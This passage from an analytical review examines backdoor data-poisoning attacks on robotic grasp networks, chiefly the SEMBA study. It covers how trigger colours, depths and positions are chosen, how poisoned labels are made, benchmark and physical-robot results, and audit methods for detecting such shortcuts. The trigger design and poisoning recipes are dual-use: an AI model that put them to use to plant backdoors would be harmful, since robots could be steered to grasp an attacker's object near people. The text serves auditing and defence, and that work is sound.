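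The depth results may reflect the camera more than the scene. A minimum depth could mean an object very close to the lens, but many systems also store a missing measurement as zero. Li and colleagues write that their minimum-depth patches look like the depth holes already present in OCID. If they are holes, the search picked out a sensor fault that any shiny surface can produce. However, in describing their robot experiment, they call the same OCID trigger's depth "maximum (hole)". An auditor should check which value stands for missing data and whether the software fills the holes before the network receives the image, as Morrison and colleagues' software did.

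### Using a second network to choose positions

The value search also returns a position, but a patch that was always in that position during training might work only there. Li and colleagues therefore chose a separate position for each image they altered. They trained a second grasp network, which they call an agent model, on OCID and Cornell together, then ran it on each image and chose the position where its output was highest.

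It is unclear from the formula which of the network's output maps it uses, but it is probably the grasp quality map. If so, the chosen position is where the second network would grasp. The pixels there aren't necessarily the ones that most influence the network's decision, because a high score at one point can depend on the shape of the whole object.

The second network always had a different design from the network under attack. The positions came from FCG-Net, a convolutional grasp network, for attacks on all the other networks, and from GR-ConvNet, another such network, for attacks on FCG-Net. Unlike the value search, the position search therefore requires grasp labels, a trained network, and some confidence that two networks will respond similarly to an image.

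### Did searching help?

To test the position search, Li and colleagues trained GR-ConvNet on Cornell with the patch at one fixed position, at random positions, or at positions the second network chose. In every case they tested it with the patch at random positions. The table gives attack accuracy, with the approximate number of hits among 89 test images in brackets.

| Patch position in training | RGB-D network | Colour-only network | Depth-only network |
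|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 79.8% (71) | 78.7% (70) | 93.3% (83) |
| Random | 89.9% (80) | 87.7% (78) | 96.7% (86) |
| Searched | 94.4% (84) | 88.8% (79) | 97.8% (87) |

Varying the position clearly helped the networks that used colour, by eight or nine images. Searching for positions added only four images for the RGB-D network and one for each of the others. Even if the two versions of the RGB-D network differed on only four images, all in favour of the searched positions, chance alone would produce such a one-sided split one time in eight. All three differences favour the searched positions, but they come from the same dataset and a single reported figure per condition. The searched positions may be slightly better than random ones, but the experiment can't establish this.

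For the value search, the comparison covered all eight colours on Cornell. This time the patch stayed in the same place in both training and testing:

| Colour of the patch | Attack accuracy | Approximate hits out of 89 |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 96.6% | 86 |
| Magenta | 92.1% | 82 |
| Blue | 89.9% | 80 |
| Cyan | 89.9% | 80 |
| Red | 88.8% | 79 |
| Green | 87.7% | 78 |
| Yellow | 78.7% | 70 |
| White | 58.4% | 52 |

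According to the search, black stands out most in Cornell and white stands out least, and they came first and last in the experiment. The gap of 34 images between them is far too large to be due to chance. However, black led magenta by only four images, and the five colours from magenta to green were within four images of one another. The experiment therefore supports the general claim that a patch works better if it contrasts strongly with its surroundings.

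A person could probably have made the same choice by looking at the photographs and picking the colour least like the table. Li and colleagues did not compare their search with human judgement, so its practical advantage is unknown. The advantage may be greater for depth, which people can't judge from an ordinary photograph.

But the depth results give the search little support. The maximum depth, which the search recommended, worked as a trigger on 96.6% of images, and the minimum worked on 94.4%, a difference of two images. An auditor who checked only the maximum would miss a value that was almost as effective.

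Mixing some of the least distinctive value into the patch, to make it more robust to interference, raised attack accuracy from 96.6% to 97.8% for colour (one image) and from 96.6% to 98.9% for depth (two images). Accuracy on clean images was 87.6% with the mixed depth patch and 91.0% with the plain one, a difference of three images.

The two experiments show how much position can matter. A colour-only network trained with a fixed patch scored 78.7% when the patch moved in testing, compared with 97.8% for the mixed patch that stayed in place. The network had probably learned the position as part of the trigger, much as networks did in One-Pixel Shortcut.

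### Objects that already appear together

A trigger can also be an ordinary object. *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets* (Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2022) looks for such objects in two large public collections, ImageNet and Open Images. These collections already contain many photographs of a possible trigger next to something else, whereas researchers who study physical triggers usually have to photograph them by hand. An earlier dataset of about 3,000 images in ten classes took months to make.

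The method needs a list of all the objects in each image. Open Images already had lists that people had checked, and Wenger and colleagues used separate software to generate lists for ImageNet. They then built a graph in which each object class is a point and a line joins any two classes that appear in the same image. The weight of each line is the number of images that contain both classes.

A good trigger object should appear with many other classes, and often with each of them. Wenger and colleagues searched for such objects using four standard measures of how central a point is in a graph. The simplest, degree, counts a point's direct neighbours. Its weighted form also accounts for how many images the point shares with each neighbour.

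The next step is to choose the classes that the trigger could affect. Suppose that in a collection of workshop photographs, a roll of tape appears with scissors in 40 images, with a stapler in 30 and with a mug in 20. Scissors and staplers also appear together in 25 images. If an attacker used tape as the trigger for all three, the network might learn to associate the wrong label with the combination of scissors and stapler rather than with the tape. The method therefore looks for the largest group of objects that appear with the tape but rarely with one another, here the mug plus either the scissors or the stapler. It ignores any co-occurrence found in fewer than a chosen number of images. Finding the largest group exactly would take too long in a big co-occurrence graph, so the program uses an approximation.

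One of the triggers this procedure found in Open Images was jeans, which appeared in 81 to 268 images of each of five classes: scarves, skateboards, guitars, high heels and motorcycles. An attacker could use these 709 photographs without editing them, by changing only their labels, for instance by labelling every photograph of a guitar with jeans as some other class. Wenger and colleagues report that networks trained on such data behaved like those trained on photographs taken for the purpose. An auditor who looked only for edited images would miss the attack, because it changes only the labels.

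This method would need some changes for grasping. The graph would have no lines for Cornell and Jacquard, which have one object per image, but it could be built for OCID. If the network is class-agnostic, the attacker also doesn't need to choose a group of classes to mislabel. It would be more useful to count how often each kind of object has a marked grasp. If labellers had marked a grasp on nearly every roll of tape but only half of the other objects, tape would be worth testing as a natural trigger.

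A list of objects can also be too coarse. *FlowHijack* (2026), a study of backdoors in vision-language-action models, describes one trigger that is an object, a white bag in the background, and another that is an object's state, a lid on a cup. When the cup on the table is covered, the robot fails to pick up a bowl because its gripper closes on empty air. A search that records only "cup" would not distinguish covered cups from uncovered ones.

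### Asking a language model for plausible objects

In *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) select trigger objects that need not appear in the dataset. They give a language model such as GPT-4 the dataset's class names and ask for common objects that would look natural beside those classes. A generative image editor then adds each suggested object to a sample of the images, and a vision-language model checks whether the object is present and fits the background. An object qualifies if at least about half of its edited images meet both criteria.

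For photographs of 15 dog breeds, the selected objects included a red flower and a harness. For photographs of 11 kinds of food, they included nuts and a strawberry. For a more varied collection of 20 classes, ranging from animals to vehicles, they included a lemon and a beach ball.

These objects worked as triggers in image classification. With 5% of the training images altered, ResNet-18 assigned the attacker's label to 95.65% of edited dog pictures with a red flower and 89.69% of those with a harness. In new photographs containing the real objects, 100 for each, the rates fell to 65% and 61%. A plain black-and-white grid worked on 99.57% of edited pictures, but it stopped working when the researchers printed the pictures and photographed them again. The red flower still worked on 97.62% of these reprinted pictures.

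The language model suggested a food bag for the dog pictures and a bowl for the food pictures, but the second check rejected both because the image editor often failed to insert them convincingly. Wang and colleagues tried to alter 10% of the training images with each object, but managed only 0.91% with the food bag and 8.34% with the bowl. Both objects were less effective triggers than the selected ones, though this may only reflect the smaller number of altered images, especially for the food bag. The comparison shows that the check removes objects that are hard to insert, but not that these objects would make poor triggers in real photographs.

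It is also harder to find a plausible trigger object when the scenes vary a lot. In a dataset of animals and vehicles, Wang and colleagues found no object that looked natural in every picture. A red flower still worked as a trigger but looked odd in some of the vehicle pictures, while a harness made sense only for the animals. In tabletop grasping, by contrast, nearly any small object looks natural on a cluttered table, so asking for plausible objects would rule out very little. An auditor would get a more useful list by describing a particular workplace, with its usual tools, packaging and clothing.

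The language model also doesn't use the training images. It can name an object that would seem ordinary to people, but it can't predict how easily a grasp network would learn it. The pixel search, by contrast, finds pixel values that should be easy to learn but may look strange on a table.

### Turning the searches into an audit

Each method gives an auditor a list of features to check.

| Search | What it needs | What it finds | What it can miss |
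|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel values (Li and colleagues) | Images | Extreme colours and depths unlike the rest of the dataset | Shapes, patterns and ordinary objects |
| Positions (Li and colleagues) | Images, grasp labels and a second trained network | Places where another network would grasp | Links between a feature and the labels |
| Objects that appear together (Wenger and colleagues) | A list of the objects in every image | Objects that appear often and with many classes | Unlisted objects and object states |
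| Language model (Wang and colleagues) | Class names, an image editor and a model that checks pictures | Objects that would look natural in the scenes | Features that look unnatural but are easy to learn |

After a pixel search, the auditor can look for patches with values close to those that stood out and check how people labelled them. The search should still work on already poisoned data, because small patches in varying positions barely change the averages at any one pixel. In Li and colleagues' poisoned images, the only marked grasp was on the patch, because they deleted all the others. A program could easily list images in which visible objects have no marked grasp. This would catch their attack, though another attack might not leave objects unmarked.

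After searching the dataset for an object, the auditor can compare the labels of images that contain it with the labels of images that don't. If a language model suggests objects that the training images don't contain, the auditor can photograph those objects and use the pictures to test the trained network.

These searches lack a measure of whether a feature is already linked to the labels. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) introduces one for medical data, called G-AUDIT. It scores each recorded attribute, such as a patient's age or the year of the image, on two scales. Utility is how much the attribute reveals about the label, and detectability is how well a network can predict the attribute from the image. These roughly correspond to Hermann and colleagues' predictivity and availability, but an auditor can measure them before training the network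 that will do the task.

They tested this on 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, labelled malignant or benign. These are some of the scores:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Original image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Original image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Patient's sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |

The riskiest attributes were unrelated to the patient. Image size can reveal which camera or clinic an image came from, and a network could still detect the original size after the researchers had resized all the images to the same dimensions. In a grasp dataset, the corresponding attributes might be the background, the lighting, the camera or the person who marked the grasps.

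Drenkow and colleagues estimated the possible damage by adding an artificial mark that a network could always detect and varying how closely it matched the label. They then reversed this relationship in the test images. When the mark matched the label as closely as the real attributes did, AUC fell by about 0.2 in the worst case. AUC is a measure of accuracy on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

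The method works only for attributes that someone has recorded. An expert also has to decide whether a high score is a problem, since a handle that is easy to see and coincides with good grasps may be what the network should learn.

Utility also underrates rare triggers, because it is based on mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty about the label once the attribute is known. Suppose 100 of 1,000 image patches are labelled as good grasps. If 100 patches are orange and 80 of those are good grasps, orange provides about 0.26 bits of information. If only ten patches carry a planted mark and all ten are labelled good, the mark provides about 0.03 bits. A patch with the mark is more likely to be labelled good than an orange one, but the mark ranks far lower because it is rare. An auditor looking for backdoors should therefore also check how often patches with each rare feature are labelled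 good.

An auditor can check which parts of an image a trained network relies on. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) compares three networks: the one under test, one trained for the same task on balanced data, and one trained to predict a suspected attribute, such as a person's sex. The method divides the images into regions and ranks them by their importance to each network. If the tested network's ranking is more similar to the attribute network's than the balanced network's ranking is, the tested network may be using a shortcut, and the regions that account for the similarity show where the shortcut is in the image.

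Averaging by region worked on faces, chest X-rays and brain scans, where a given region shows much the same thing in every image. In a grasp dataset, an object or patch can lie anywhere, so averaging would probably blur it. The auditor would have to rank kinds of object or surface instead, and would still need labels for the suspected attribute.

A suspicious feature may also turn out to be harmless. *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (2026) reports that a classifier could detect a statistical flaw in synthetic training data for language models, but the trained model showed no measurable sign of using the flaw as a shortcut. The paper recommends following up a quick search with an experiment before trying to remove the flaw.

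For grasping, the experiment could require fairly little compute. An auditor could train a small network such as GG-CNN with and without the suspicious images, add the suspected feature to separate test images, and count how often the network's best grasp lands on it. Li and colleagues ran part of this test. They trained networks on untouched OCID images, then showed them the patch they had designed through their search. The networks often chose the patch early in training, but much less often once their accuracy on ordinary images had levelled off. An auditor who stopped training after a few passes would therefore overestimate the danger from clean data.

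## Why can one trigger outrank every object in every scene?

A classifier gives one answer for a whole image, so a backdoor in a classifier has to push one class above all the others. In the traffic-sign experiment by Gu and colleagues, the sticker had to make "speed limit" score higher than "stop" while most of the picture still showed a stop sign. A grasp network scores every pixel, and the software then looks for the highest score. If T is the set of pixels that the trigger covers and Q(p) is the quality score at pixel p, the attack works whenever

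highest Q(p) inside T > highest Q(p) outside T.

This condition doesn't depend on the objects' classes or on how the network ranks the other objects among themselves. A patch that reliably scores 0.98 outranks a sponge, a cup and a pen, even if it never appeared beside any of them in a training image.

Li and colleagues describe the lack of classes as a difficulty for the attacker, but it also simplifies the attack in one respect, because the attacker needs only one kind of label, a good grasp at a certain place. The score at the patch also depends mainly on nearby pixels, so an object across the table doesn't count against the patch the way a stop sign counts against the label "speed limit".

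In the SEMBA attack, the trigger also marks where the robot will go. The attacker doesn't need to plan a movement, because the ordinary grasping software takes the gripper to the patch. In *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, by contrast, the attacker puts the trigger in a part of the workspace away from the task and alters a segment of the recorded movement, so that the trigger sets off a failure chosen in advance.

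A single region can also get the highest score in a network that nobody has poisoned. In *Multimodal Adversarial Quality Policy for Safe Grasping*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) computed colour-and-depth patches against five trained grasp networks. The method raises the average score inside the patch and pulls the patch's lowest score towards the highest score outside it, which is close to the condition above. The patches reached 70.1% to 97.2% on Cornell and 85.7% to 97.6% on OCID by the paper's own measure of success. However, these are adversarial patches, whereas a SEMBA trigger is a nearly plain square that gets its high score from the training data.

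### What the network learns from a poisoned image

To make a poisoned example, Li and colleagues add the patch to an ordinary training image at the spot where a second network would grasp. They then delete every marked grasp in the image and mark a single new one on the patch. Ainetter and Fraundorfer's totals for OCID work out to an average of six or seven objects and about 43 marked grasps per image. Deleting these marks changes the value of a pixel in the middle of a pen, for example, from 1 to 0.

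*Antipodal Robotic Grasping using Generative Residual Convolutional Neural Network* (Kumra, Joshi and Sahin, 2019) trained the original GR-ConvNet with a slightly different loss from GG-CNN's. That loss equals half the squared error whenever the error is below 1, so the ideal score at a pixel is still the share of similar training pixels that have the value 1.

Every pixel in the middle of the patch has the value 1, because every patch has a marked grasp. For an object, the share of pixels with the value 1 is usually lower, because people mark some good grasps and overlook others. Suppose the share is 80% for a certain kind of object pixel in the clean images, and the network scores objects the same way whether or not a patch is present. If the attacker poisons a quarter of the images, the object's score falls to 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. If the attacker poisons one image in 20, it falls to 0.76.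 Both scores are lower than the patch's.

A network that can detect the patch from elsewhere in the image could do better on the training data by keeping the object's score at 0.8 when no patch is present and lowering it towards 0 when there is one. The trigger would then rank first partly because the objects' scores fall. This is plausible because *Quality-focused Active Adversarial Policy for Safe Grasping in Human-Robot Interaction* reports that a computed patch can lower the scores of objects next to it. Li and colleagues do not compare the objects' scores with and without the trigger, so it is unclear whether this happens in their networks.

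The varied training images help the network separate the patch from its surroundings. The objects, the background, the patch's position and the colour of small parts of the patch all change between poisoned images, so only the patch consistently predicts the label. The clean images show the same kinds of object and background without a patch and with their ordinary labels, so nothing in the training data ties the patch to a particular object. The network's convolutional filters also help it recognise the patch in new positions.

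The effect of the deleted labels is less clear, because Li and colleagues did not train a network on poisoned images that kept their original labels. With those labels kept, the patch would still score 1 in the ideal calculation and the object would score 0.8, so the trigger might still outrank the object, though by a smaller margin.

### Results for five networks

Li and colleagues tested five grasp networks on four datasets. They poisoned 25% of the training images in Cornell and CBRGD, and 5% in Jacquard and OCID. The table shows original, clean and attack accuracy, in that order, for the versions of the networks that use both colour and depth.

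| Network | Cornell | Jacquard | CBRGD | OCID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCG-Net | 94.4 / 94.4 / 96.6% | 90.9 / 89.7 / 88.2% | 83.0 / 81.7 / 97.6% | 55.4 / 54.2 / 99.4% |
| GR-ConvNet | 97.7 / 91.0 / 94.4% | 94.6 / 89.0 / 87.2% | 84.1 / 81.7 / 98.8% | 61.6 / 57.6 / 97.2% |
| GG-CNN | 85.4 / 84.3 / 92.1% | 85.4 / 85.1 / 77.9% | 83.0 / 76.8 / 86.6% | 29.4 / 23.2 / 89.8% |
| GG-CNN2 | 92.1 / 89.9 / 91.0% | 91.1 / 89.3 / 91.0% | 91.5 / 90.2 / 93.9% | 40.7 / 40.1 / 96.6% |
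| SE-ResUNet | 98.2 / 95.5 / 93.3% | 95.7 / 91.1 / 90.6% | 86.6 / 86.6 / 87.8% | 61.0 / 58.8 / 89.8% |

The attack was also tested on Cornell against colour-only and depth-only versions of each network, which makes 30 combinations in all. Attack accuracy was above 90% in 19 of them and between 85% and 90% in eight. The other three were GG-CNN on Jacquard (77.9%), the colour-only GG-CNN2 on Cornell (84.2%) and the depth-only GG-CNN2 on Cornell (59.6%). The depth-only GG-CNN2 was also poor at ordinary grasps, with a clean accuracy of just 64.0%. The best result, 99.4% for FCG-Net on OCID, means one miss in about 177 test images.

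Li and colleagues argue that networks learn the trigger more easily than they learn ordinary objects. As evidence, they write that more than half of the attack accuracies on Cornell exceed both the clean and the original accuracies. By their figures, ten of the 15 exceed the clean accuracy, but only six exceed both.

Even those comparisons are biased in the trigger's favour. *Double-Dot Network for Antipodal Grasp Detection* (2021) notes that Cornell's labels are less complete than Jacquard's, so testing on Cornell counts some good grasps as errors, whereas a trigger in a test image always has a label. On Jacquard, attack accuracy was lower than clean accuracy for four of the five networks, which suggests that incomplete labels may account for part of the trigger's apparent advantage on Cornell. However, Jacquard's lower poison rate could also explain the lower attack accuracy.

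### How much ordinary accuracy falls

Clean accuracy was lower than original accuracy in 27 of the 30 combinations and equal in the other three. Most of the drops are small, but they are too consistent to be chance alone. They also make sense, because poisoned images train the network to treat the objects in them as not worth grasping.

The size of the largest drops in accuracy is less certain. GR-ConvNet's accuracy on Cornell appears to fall from 97.7% to 91.0%, but the two figures come from networks trained by different groups. Li and colleagues took the first figure from Kumra and colleagues, who averaged three of their own training runs. When Xie and colleagues, who include two of SEMBA's three authors, trained the same network on clean Cornell images, it scored 96.2%, which would make the drop about five points. On OCID, their clean GR-ConvNet scored 58.2%, only 0.6 points above the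 poisoned one.

Other baselines have the same problem. For four of the 20 results in the table, Li and colleagues took the original accuracy from other papers. Clean accuracy is on average 4.9 points below the original in those four results, and 2.0 points below it in the 16 whose baselines they measured themselves. The original accuracies in the two groups' experiments differ by up to 4.5 points for the same network and dataset, so an owner could easily mistake the accuracy lost to a backdoor for ordinary variation between training runs.

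### How many poisoned images does the attack need?

Li and colleagues varied the poison rate for GR-ConvNet on OCID. The image counts in the table are approximate and based on the size of the training set.

| Poison rate | Poisoned images | Averaged attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 26.5% |
| 0.04% | 1 | 46.8% |
| 0.2% | 3 | 63.5% |
| 1% | 16 | 78.4% |
| 5% | 79 | 84.9% |
| 25% | 400 | 93.8% |
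| 90% | 1,430 | 96.4% |

These percentages summarize attack accuracy across training, not in the finished networks. Li and colleagues divided the 50 training epochs, or passes through the data, into ten groups of five, took the highest attack accuracy in each group, and averaged the ten values. Choosing the best of five inflates the result, while including the early epochs can lower it. At a poison rate of 5%, the average is 84.9%, but the benchmark result for the same network, dataset and rate is 97.2%.

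The averaging matters most for the first row. Suppose a network is trained on clean data over ten groups of epochs, and the highest rate at which it chooses the patch is 90% of images in each of the first two groups and about 11% in each of the other eight. The average of those highest rates would be 26.5%, although the finished network would choose the patch in at most about 11% of images.

Li and colleagues conclude that the attack is effective from a poison rate of 5%, but their table shows no clear threshold there. A single poisoned image appears to raise the average by 20 points. They report one figure for each rate and no repeated runs, so it is unclear whether such a large jump would hold up. They also don't report clean accuracy at these rates. At a poison rate of 90%, nearly every training image has lost the labels on its objects, so the network may be bad at ordinary grasping, which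 its owner would probably notice.

### Why the patch attracts some untampered networks

The high attack accuracy at zero poisoning comes from the early epochs, when networks trained on clean OCID images often chose the patch. Li and colleagues found this early peak in GR-ConvNet, FCG-Net and GG-CNN. When they trained the same networks with 5% poisoned images, attack accuracy stayed high for most epochs.

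They attribute this to natural shortcuts in the dataset that closely resemble their patch. If this is right, something in the clean OCID images links extreme colours or depths to good grasps, and the networks learn this link before better rules. A simpler explanation is that a network that has barely started training may respond strongly to any extreme input or sharp edge, and the search chose the patch because its values are far from the average. As training continues, the network learns which contrasts to ignore.

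Researchers could separate these explanations by moving the grasp marks to random places in the clean images and retraining the networks. The early effect should disappear if it depends on a link between the patch's values and good grasps, but it could remain if contrast alone is enough to cause it. Either way, the decline suggests that the patch is a much weaker trigger in a fully trained clean network than in a poisoned one.

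### Comparison with triggers in classifiers

Abad, Tajalli and colleagues had already studied many of the same factors in image classifiers. For *SoK* (2023), they trained 11,120 backdoored models using four network designs and three datasets, varying the size, position and colour of square triggers and using poison rates from 0.5% to 2%. They repeated each experiment five times, whereas the SEMBA study reports a single figure for each setting.

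The trigger's size had more effect than the poison rate. In one comparison at a poison rate of 1%, widening the trigger from 6% to 8% of the image's width raised the success rate for ResNet from 40% to more than 90%. Li and colleagues do not report varying the size of their patch, so their series shows how the poison rate affects only one kind of patch. A smaller or larger patch could considerably change the number of images needed.

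Abad and colleagues found no trigger colour or position that worked best in every case. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits on black backgrounds, white triggers in the corners worked well but black ones worked poorly. This agrees with the SEMBA results, in which a patch worked better when it contrasted with its surroundings.

The backdoor affected clean accuracy differently in the two studies. In the classifiers, it usually lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point, and the drop grew with the poison rate. Li and colleagues used much higher poison rates and also deleted correct labels, so somewhat larger drops are unsurprising.

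Abad and colleagues also suggest that larger networks are more vulnerable because they can learn more patterns from a few examples. The grasp networks don't show a trend with size. GG-CNN, a very small network, had the lowest attack accuracy on Jacquard and CBRGD, but GG-CNN2, an enlarged but still small version, had the highest on Jacquard.

### Colour and depth together

SEMBA's patches change both the colour and the depth of an image. To find out whether the attack needs both, Li and colleagues poisoned GR-ConvNet's OCID training images in three ways, then tested each network with the same kind of patch it had seen in training. The attack accuracies are averages over training, as in the poison-rate series.

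| Poisoned channels | Clean accuracy | Averaged attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and depth | 57.6% | 84.9% |
| Colour only | 56.5% | 73.6% |
| Depth only | 59.3% | 2.5% |

The depth-only patch failed on OCID, although three of the five depth-only networks on Cornell had attack accuracies above 95%. One likely reason is that the OCID patch imitates a depth hole, and OCID already contains many of these. The network learns from the clean images that a hole is usually not a place to grasp, and one poisoned image in 20 may not be enough to override that. A blue square with a hole in exactly the same place is much rarer, which could explain why depth helped when Li and colleagues combined it with colour.

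The networks' inputs also differ. A depth-only network can fit the poisoned labels only by using the depth patch, while GR-ConvNet also received the untouched colour image. Training a depth-only network on OCID would show whether the dataset or the extra colour information caused the failure, but Li and colleagues do not report this test.

### Does the attack get stronger in clutter?

Li and colleagues conclude that their attack works better in more complex scenes. They cite the two cluttered datasets, CBRGD and OCID, where attack accuracy is often far above clean accuracy. Averaging the five networks shows where that difference comes from.

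| Dataset | Scenes | Poison rate | Average clean accuracy | Average attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cornell | One object | 25% | 91.0% | 93.5% |
| CBRGD | Clutter | 25% | 83.4% | 92.9% |
| Jacquard | One object | 5% | 88.8% | 87.0% |
| OCID | Clutter | 5% | 46.8% | 94.6% |

Attack accuracy is only about one point higher on OCID than on Cornell, while clean accuracy is 44 points lower, so almost all of the wider gap comes from worse performance on ordinary grasps. Comparing datasets with equal poison rates gives mixed results, with attack accuracy slightly lower on CBRGD than on Cornell but almost eight points higher on OCID than on Jacquard. Jacquard and OCID differ in much more than clutter, since Jacquard is simulated, OCID is real, and they have different triggers. Li and colleagues also randomly rotated and zoomed the training images for every dataset except Jacquard.

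The two accuracies measure tasks of different difficulty. On a clean OCID image, the network must find a workable grasp in a pile of partly hidden objects and get its angle and width roughly right, while on a triggered image it must find a square of a known colour. The square may simply be easier to locate. Original accuracy on OCID is only 29% to 62%, and this low accuracy may be partly due to the networks. Ainetter and Fraundorfer's larger network did much better on the same dataset, although by a different measure.

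A trigger could also succeed more easily when the network is weak. If the network can only narrow its choice to a group of pixels, 30% of which have the value 1, its ideal score for each of them is 0.3. The patch then has to score above 0.3, whereas a clearly graspable object on an empty table might score 0.8. The computed patches of Xie and colleagues fit this explanation, because they did better on OCID than on Cornell for four of the five networks, none of which had been poisoned. The higher success in clutter may therefore have little to do with the backdoor.

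Still, the OCID results are evidence of a strong trigger, because each extra object in a scene could outrank the patch. If each object had an independent 2% chance of doing so, at least one would outrank it in about 18% of scenes with ten objects. FCG-Net missed only one triggered image on OCID, so it must usually have scored the patch higher than everything else in the scene.

To fully test the claim about clutter, researchers would need to vary the number of objects while keeping the network, trigger and background the same. OCID offers a partial test because its scenes range from simple to complex. Li and colleagues could use their existing results to check whether attack accuracy rises with the number of objects in an image.

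The benchmarks also don't show whether a network trained on one dataset would still choose the trigger patch in images from another, where the cameras, tables and lighting are different. Li and colleagues derived each patch from the dataset on which they trained and tested the network. Li's dissertation includes a test across datasets for computed adversarial patches but lists none for the backdoor triggers. The results therefore show that a trigger can outrank many kinds of object, but only in new images from the dataset used for training.

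## Do such triggers work on physical robots?

In the benchmark tests, a program adds the trigger to each image as a flat square with exact pixel values. A physical trigger must stay recognisable despite printing, uneven light, camera noise and awkward angles, and the gripper then has to close on it. Researchers in several laboratories have made triggers work under these conditions, both with grasp networks and with robots that plan or learn whole movements. Success rates vary widely, partly because researchers define success differently.

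### Tests with a trigger on a wooden cube

Li and colleagues tested their attack on a small robot arm, with a depth camera mounted apart from the arm and pointing down at the objects. They fixed the trigger to a wooden cube and moved it by hand to different places in the camera's view. When the network responded to the trigger, they quickly pulled their hand away, and the arm reached for the cube.

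All the tests used GR-ConvNet with both colour and depth as input, and the training images were poisoned at the same rates as in the benchmark tests. The single-object tests used a network trained on Cornell, with 20 attacks on each of ten objects, including a banana, a wrench and a stapler. The clutter tests used a network trained on OCID, with 20 attacks in each of ten piles of soft toys. Each percentage in the table therefore comes from 200 trials. The two "ordinary" columns show how the poisoned networks performed with no trigger in view.

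| Scene and trigger | Ordinary grasp predicted correctly | Ordinary grasp completed | Trigger chosen | Trigger grasped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object, printed black square | 95.5% | 92.5% | 70.5% | 68.5% |
| Clutter, printed blue square | 78.0% | 69.5% | 93.5% | 81.5% |
| Clutter, smartwatch with a blue screen (colour and depth) | 78.5% | Not reported | 95.5% | Not reported |
| Clutter, smartwatch with a black screen (depth) | 79.0% | Not reported | 81.5% | Not reported |

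When the network chose the trigger, the arm picked it up in 137 of 141 cases with single objects and 163 of 187 in clutter. In clutter, the arm was about as reliable with ordinary objects, completing 139 of the 156 grasps that the network had predicted correctly.

On benchmark images, the same kind of network chose the trigger 94.4% of the time on Cornell and 97.2% on OCID. The printed black square therefore did much worse than its digital version, while the blue one did almost as well. One likely reason is that the Cornell trigger combined black with maximum depth, and a print reproduces only the colour. The top of a cube is always closer to the camera than the table is, so a real cube can't show maximum depth unless the sensor makes an error. The blue print also lacked the depth component of its trigger and still worked, but the two networks may have relied on depth to different degrees.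 Li and colleagues had already noted that their Cornell networks were more sensitive to depth triggers than to colour ones.

The competing object mattered too. The network chose the trigger in 19 of 20 trials with a glue container but in only 5 of 20 with a strawberry. Li and colleagues do not explain the difference, which is far too large to be chance. The difference fits the general rule that such an attack works only if the trigger outranks the best grasp in view.

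They conclude that the attack works better in clutter than with single objects. However, the two tests used different training data, poison rates, trigger colours and objects. The network also did worse on the soft toys than on the household objects in the ordinary results, so grasps on the toys may have had lower scores that were easier to outrank.

The cluttered tests also do not clearly support Li and colleagues' ranking of the combined colour-and-depth trigger above the printed one. The difference is only four trials in 200, and the researchers kept the smartwatch near the centre of the camera's view and slightly apart from the neighbouring toys, because otherwise it would not have produced a usable depth hole.

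The black-screened smartwatch isn't a pure depth trigger either, because the colour camera still records a dark square on a wooden cube. Testing a printed black square, which leaves no hole in the depth image, would show how much of the 81.5% came from depth. This matters because the depth-only patch almost never worked in the digital OCID experiment, although that network was trained on poisoned depth images alone, while this one was trained on both halves of the trigger together.

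None of these counts involves an injury or a dangerous handover. Li and colleagues filmed demonstrations of the hand and knife scenarios but give no success rates for them. They also acknowledge that some of their scenarios are idealised.

### Would the robot have picked up the cube anyway?

Part of Li and colleagues' success rate may be due to the cube's shape rather than the trigger, because a wooden cube has flat, parallel sides that make it one of the easiest objects for a two-jawed gripper to grasp. They don't report testing the marked cube on a network trained on clean data, or a plain cube on the poisoned network, either of which would help show how much the trigger adds.

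In the single-object test, the network had two things to choose between, so choosing at random would have led it to pick the cube in about 100 of the 200 trials. It picked the cube in 141 (70.5%). But a clean network might also prefer a cube to a banana or a pair of scissors. If it chose a plain cube in 60% of trials, for example, the trigger would account for only about ten percentage points of the result.

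The 93.5% in clutter is harder to explain this way, because a random choice among many toys would rarely fall on the cube. Still, a rigid cube in a pile of soft toys could easily be the best thing to grip, so this result needs the same control.

There is some indirect evidence that the trigger matters. The clean OCID networks described earlier chose the digital patch much less often late in training, but that patch had no cube underneath it, so the experiment can't rule out an effect of the cube. Li and colleagues found that the attack became much weaker when the trigger was tilted, even though the cube was still there, but tilting a cube also changes how easy it is to grasp from above. A direct test would compare a clean and a poisoned network on plain and marked cubes in the same positions.

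### Tilted squares and unstable depth holes

Tilting weakens the attack because it changes the trigger's shape in the image. A square tilted 60° away from the camera looks half as wide in one direction. The training images showed the patch face-on, and the random rotations and zooms applied during training changed its orientation and size but not its perspective. The physical trigger therefore works when it slides across the table or turns while lying flat, but often fails when the cube tips to one side.

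Li and colleagues show such failures but don't report how the success rate depends on the angle. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024) measured this in *TrojanRobot* for a different kind of system, a small vision-language model trained to respond to a yellow CD. At 0°, the camera faces the objects squarely.

| Camera angle | Correct response to images with the trigger |
|---|---|
| 0–15° | 42% |
| 15–30° | 43% |
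| 30–45° | 30% |
| 45–60° | 25% |
| 60–75° | 0% |

The model correctly handled every image without the trigger at all these angles. A routine check from an oblique camera would therefore have revealed no problem, even with the trigger on the table.

Depth holes cause a different problem, because their shape depends on the camera as well as the object. The reflective smartwatch produced a reasonably square hole only near the camera's optical axis, the line straight out from the lens. Elsewhere, sensor noise and neighbouring objects distorted the hole, so it no longer matched the clean square in the training images. Li and colleagues say this is why the depth trigger was the weakest of the three in clutter. It probably also limits accidental triggers of this kind, since many shiny objects leave depth holes but few leave a neat square one.

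### Robots that plan or act from images

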